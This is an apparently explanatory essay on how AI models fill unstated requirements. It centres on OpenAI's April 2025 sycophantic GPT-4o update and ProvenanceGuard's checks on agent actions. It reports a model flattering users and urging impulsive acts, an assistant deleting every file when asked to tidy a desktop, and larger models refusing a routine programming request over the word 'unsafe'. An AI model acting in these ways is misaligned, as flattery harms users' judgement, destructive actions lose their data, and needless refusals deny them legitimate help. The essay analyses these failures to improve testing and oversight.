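In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o in ChatGPT sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks.

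The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but none of OpenAI's pre-launch evaluations measured it. The evaluations it did run looked good, as did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were partly about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI decided that the users' response outweighed these doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

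The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI could see the problem, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

This looks like an engineering failure, because OpenAI had a written requirement but no test for it. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, compares OpenAI's account to a good report on a service outage, except that the fault was "an AI personality bug". Most of the changes OpenAI announced also fit this view. It promised to test for sycophancy before launches, to let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good, and to announce even subtle updates. In March 2026, OpenAI listed sycophancy among the behaviours it assesses.

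The alignment view better explains why the model changed. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy. Ratings are easy to collect, but they don't always measure what is good for the user. A test for sycophancy might have detected the problem before launch, but it wouldn't have removed the cause.

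The case also complicates the idea of doing what principals intend. Users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model, so a company that considered only their preferences would have had no reason to withdraw it. OpenAI had to decide that flattery was bad for users even when they enjoyed it. Somebody has to make that judgement before anyone can write a test for flattery.

Responsibility is easier to assign. Hardly anyone opens ChatGPT and thinks to forbid flattery, so the third view makes this OpenAI's job.

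### Do more capable models close the gap?

Capability clearly helps. In several experiments, stronger models guessed more of the unstated requirements, though not every new model did better than the last. She et al. found a similar difference in how well models recognise unsupported actions. With the simple question, GPT-5 missed 27.3% of the misaligned runs on incomplete requests, while the much weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite missed 70.9%.

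But a better procedure can matter more than a better model. With ProvenanceGuard, Flash-Lite missed 4.6% of those runs, far fewer than GPT-5 did with the simple question. On workplace tasks, the model mattered more. Flash-Lite still missed 51.0% with ProvenanceGuard, while GPT-5 missed 2.3% without it.

OpenAI argues that intelligence can often replace detailed rules when a question has an objectively right answer, as in mathematics, but not when people disagree about values. It adds that "the cost of ambiguity increases" as models become more capable and widely used. OpenAI has an interest in defending its own document, but its point about ambiguity is sound because agents act on their assumptions.

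OpenAI's own tests also provide some evidence that progress has slowed. OpenAI reports that its reasoning models used to comply with the Model Spec clearly better than its other models, but that later GPT-5 models' scores cluster in the mid-to-high 80s. The tests don't yet cover agents, and the scores may partly reflect the tests' limits. Larger models can also have worse defaults. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, larger models refused a routine programming request because it involved a feature called "unsafe", while smaller ones answered it.

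A more capable model can fill a gap in a prompt only if it can find or infer the missing information. It can work out that July is a rainy month in much of China, but not that the travel company sends visa advice in a separate email, unless something it can read mentions the email.

A capable model could ask about whatever a prompt leaves unspecified, but only when someone is available to answer. Better guesses don't keep an application stable either, because an improved default is still a change. If a new model starts adding visa advice to itineraries that already come with a visa guide, customers may get conflicting advice.

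### Are a missing reminder and a deleted file the same failure?

Alignment problems and engineering problems can both arise when the user leaves something unsaid and the model fills the gap in a way the user wouldn't have wanted. In the alignment view, the vase, the visa and the file are all cases of a missing implied term.

OpenAI's Model Spec lists an assistant that deletes every file when asked to "clean up my desktop" as an example of "misaligned goals". It lists incorrect medication doses under "execution errors", where the model understands the task but performs it badly. OpenAI doesn't classify a missing visa reminder, but that failure resembles an execution error, because the model understood that the customer wanted a travel plan and wrote an incomplete one.

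She and colleagues limit ProvenanceGuard's checks to actions that change something outside the conversation, so it would check a deletion but not an itinerary. It also exempts text that an agent composes, such as the body of an email, because new text needn't come from the evidence. And since it examines only proposed actions, it can't detect omitted ones.

This is a good reason to choose remedies for the two failures separately. A harness can block a deletion until the user confirms it, and OpenAI recommends archiving old emails instead of deleting them so that the user can recover them. No comparable safeguard can catch a missing sentence, so someone has to know that the sentence should be there and check the finished answer for it.

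Missing text can be as serious as a harmful action. If an agent doesn't mention that a traveller needs a visa, the traveller can lose the whole holiday, while a deleted file may have a backup. Developers should rank failures by their likely harm to the user, and use the distinction between text and actions only to decide where to put the check.

### Are stable defaults worth slower improvement?

Developers rely on default behaviour without specifying it in their prompts, so any change to a default can break something. Yang and colleagues point out that developers may want consistent behaviour even on points they don't consider worth specifying, because it helps users learn what to expect.

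The main argument against stability is that it preserves bad defaults as well as good ones. After most measured updates, models meet a given requirement about as well as before or better, so a company that froze every default would prevent more improvements than losses. Training a new model to keep the old one's correct answers can also limit how much it improves. The size of this effect is unknown for today's largest models, which makes it hard to say how much stability is worthwhile.

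OpenAI has not promised to keep its defaults fixed. It usually writes the Model Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models, and revises it as the models change. *Model Release Notes* (2026) records an update on August 18, 2026 that removed outdated guidance for models without reasoning and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. An earlier version had advised models to show their working before answering hard calculations, but newer models learn to do this in training. A company that drops such a rule relies on the model's default behaviour, as does a developer who deletes an instruction from a prompt.

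OpenAI already makes some defaults harder to override than others. Context can override defaults for tone and style, but only an explicit instruction can override those for truthfulness and objectivity. That distinction concerns what users and developers may change within a conversation, but a company could apply a similar one to updates. It could let style change freely, and hold back or prominently announce any change that makes a model less likely to warn people about serious mistakes.

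This would have put the sycophancy update in the category that needs the most care, although OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle. This would protect the visa reminder only if the company tested for warnings of that kind. A provider could test for them without knowing about any particular travel product, by checking whether a new model still produces important warnings without being asked, across many kinds of request.
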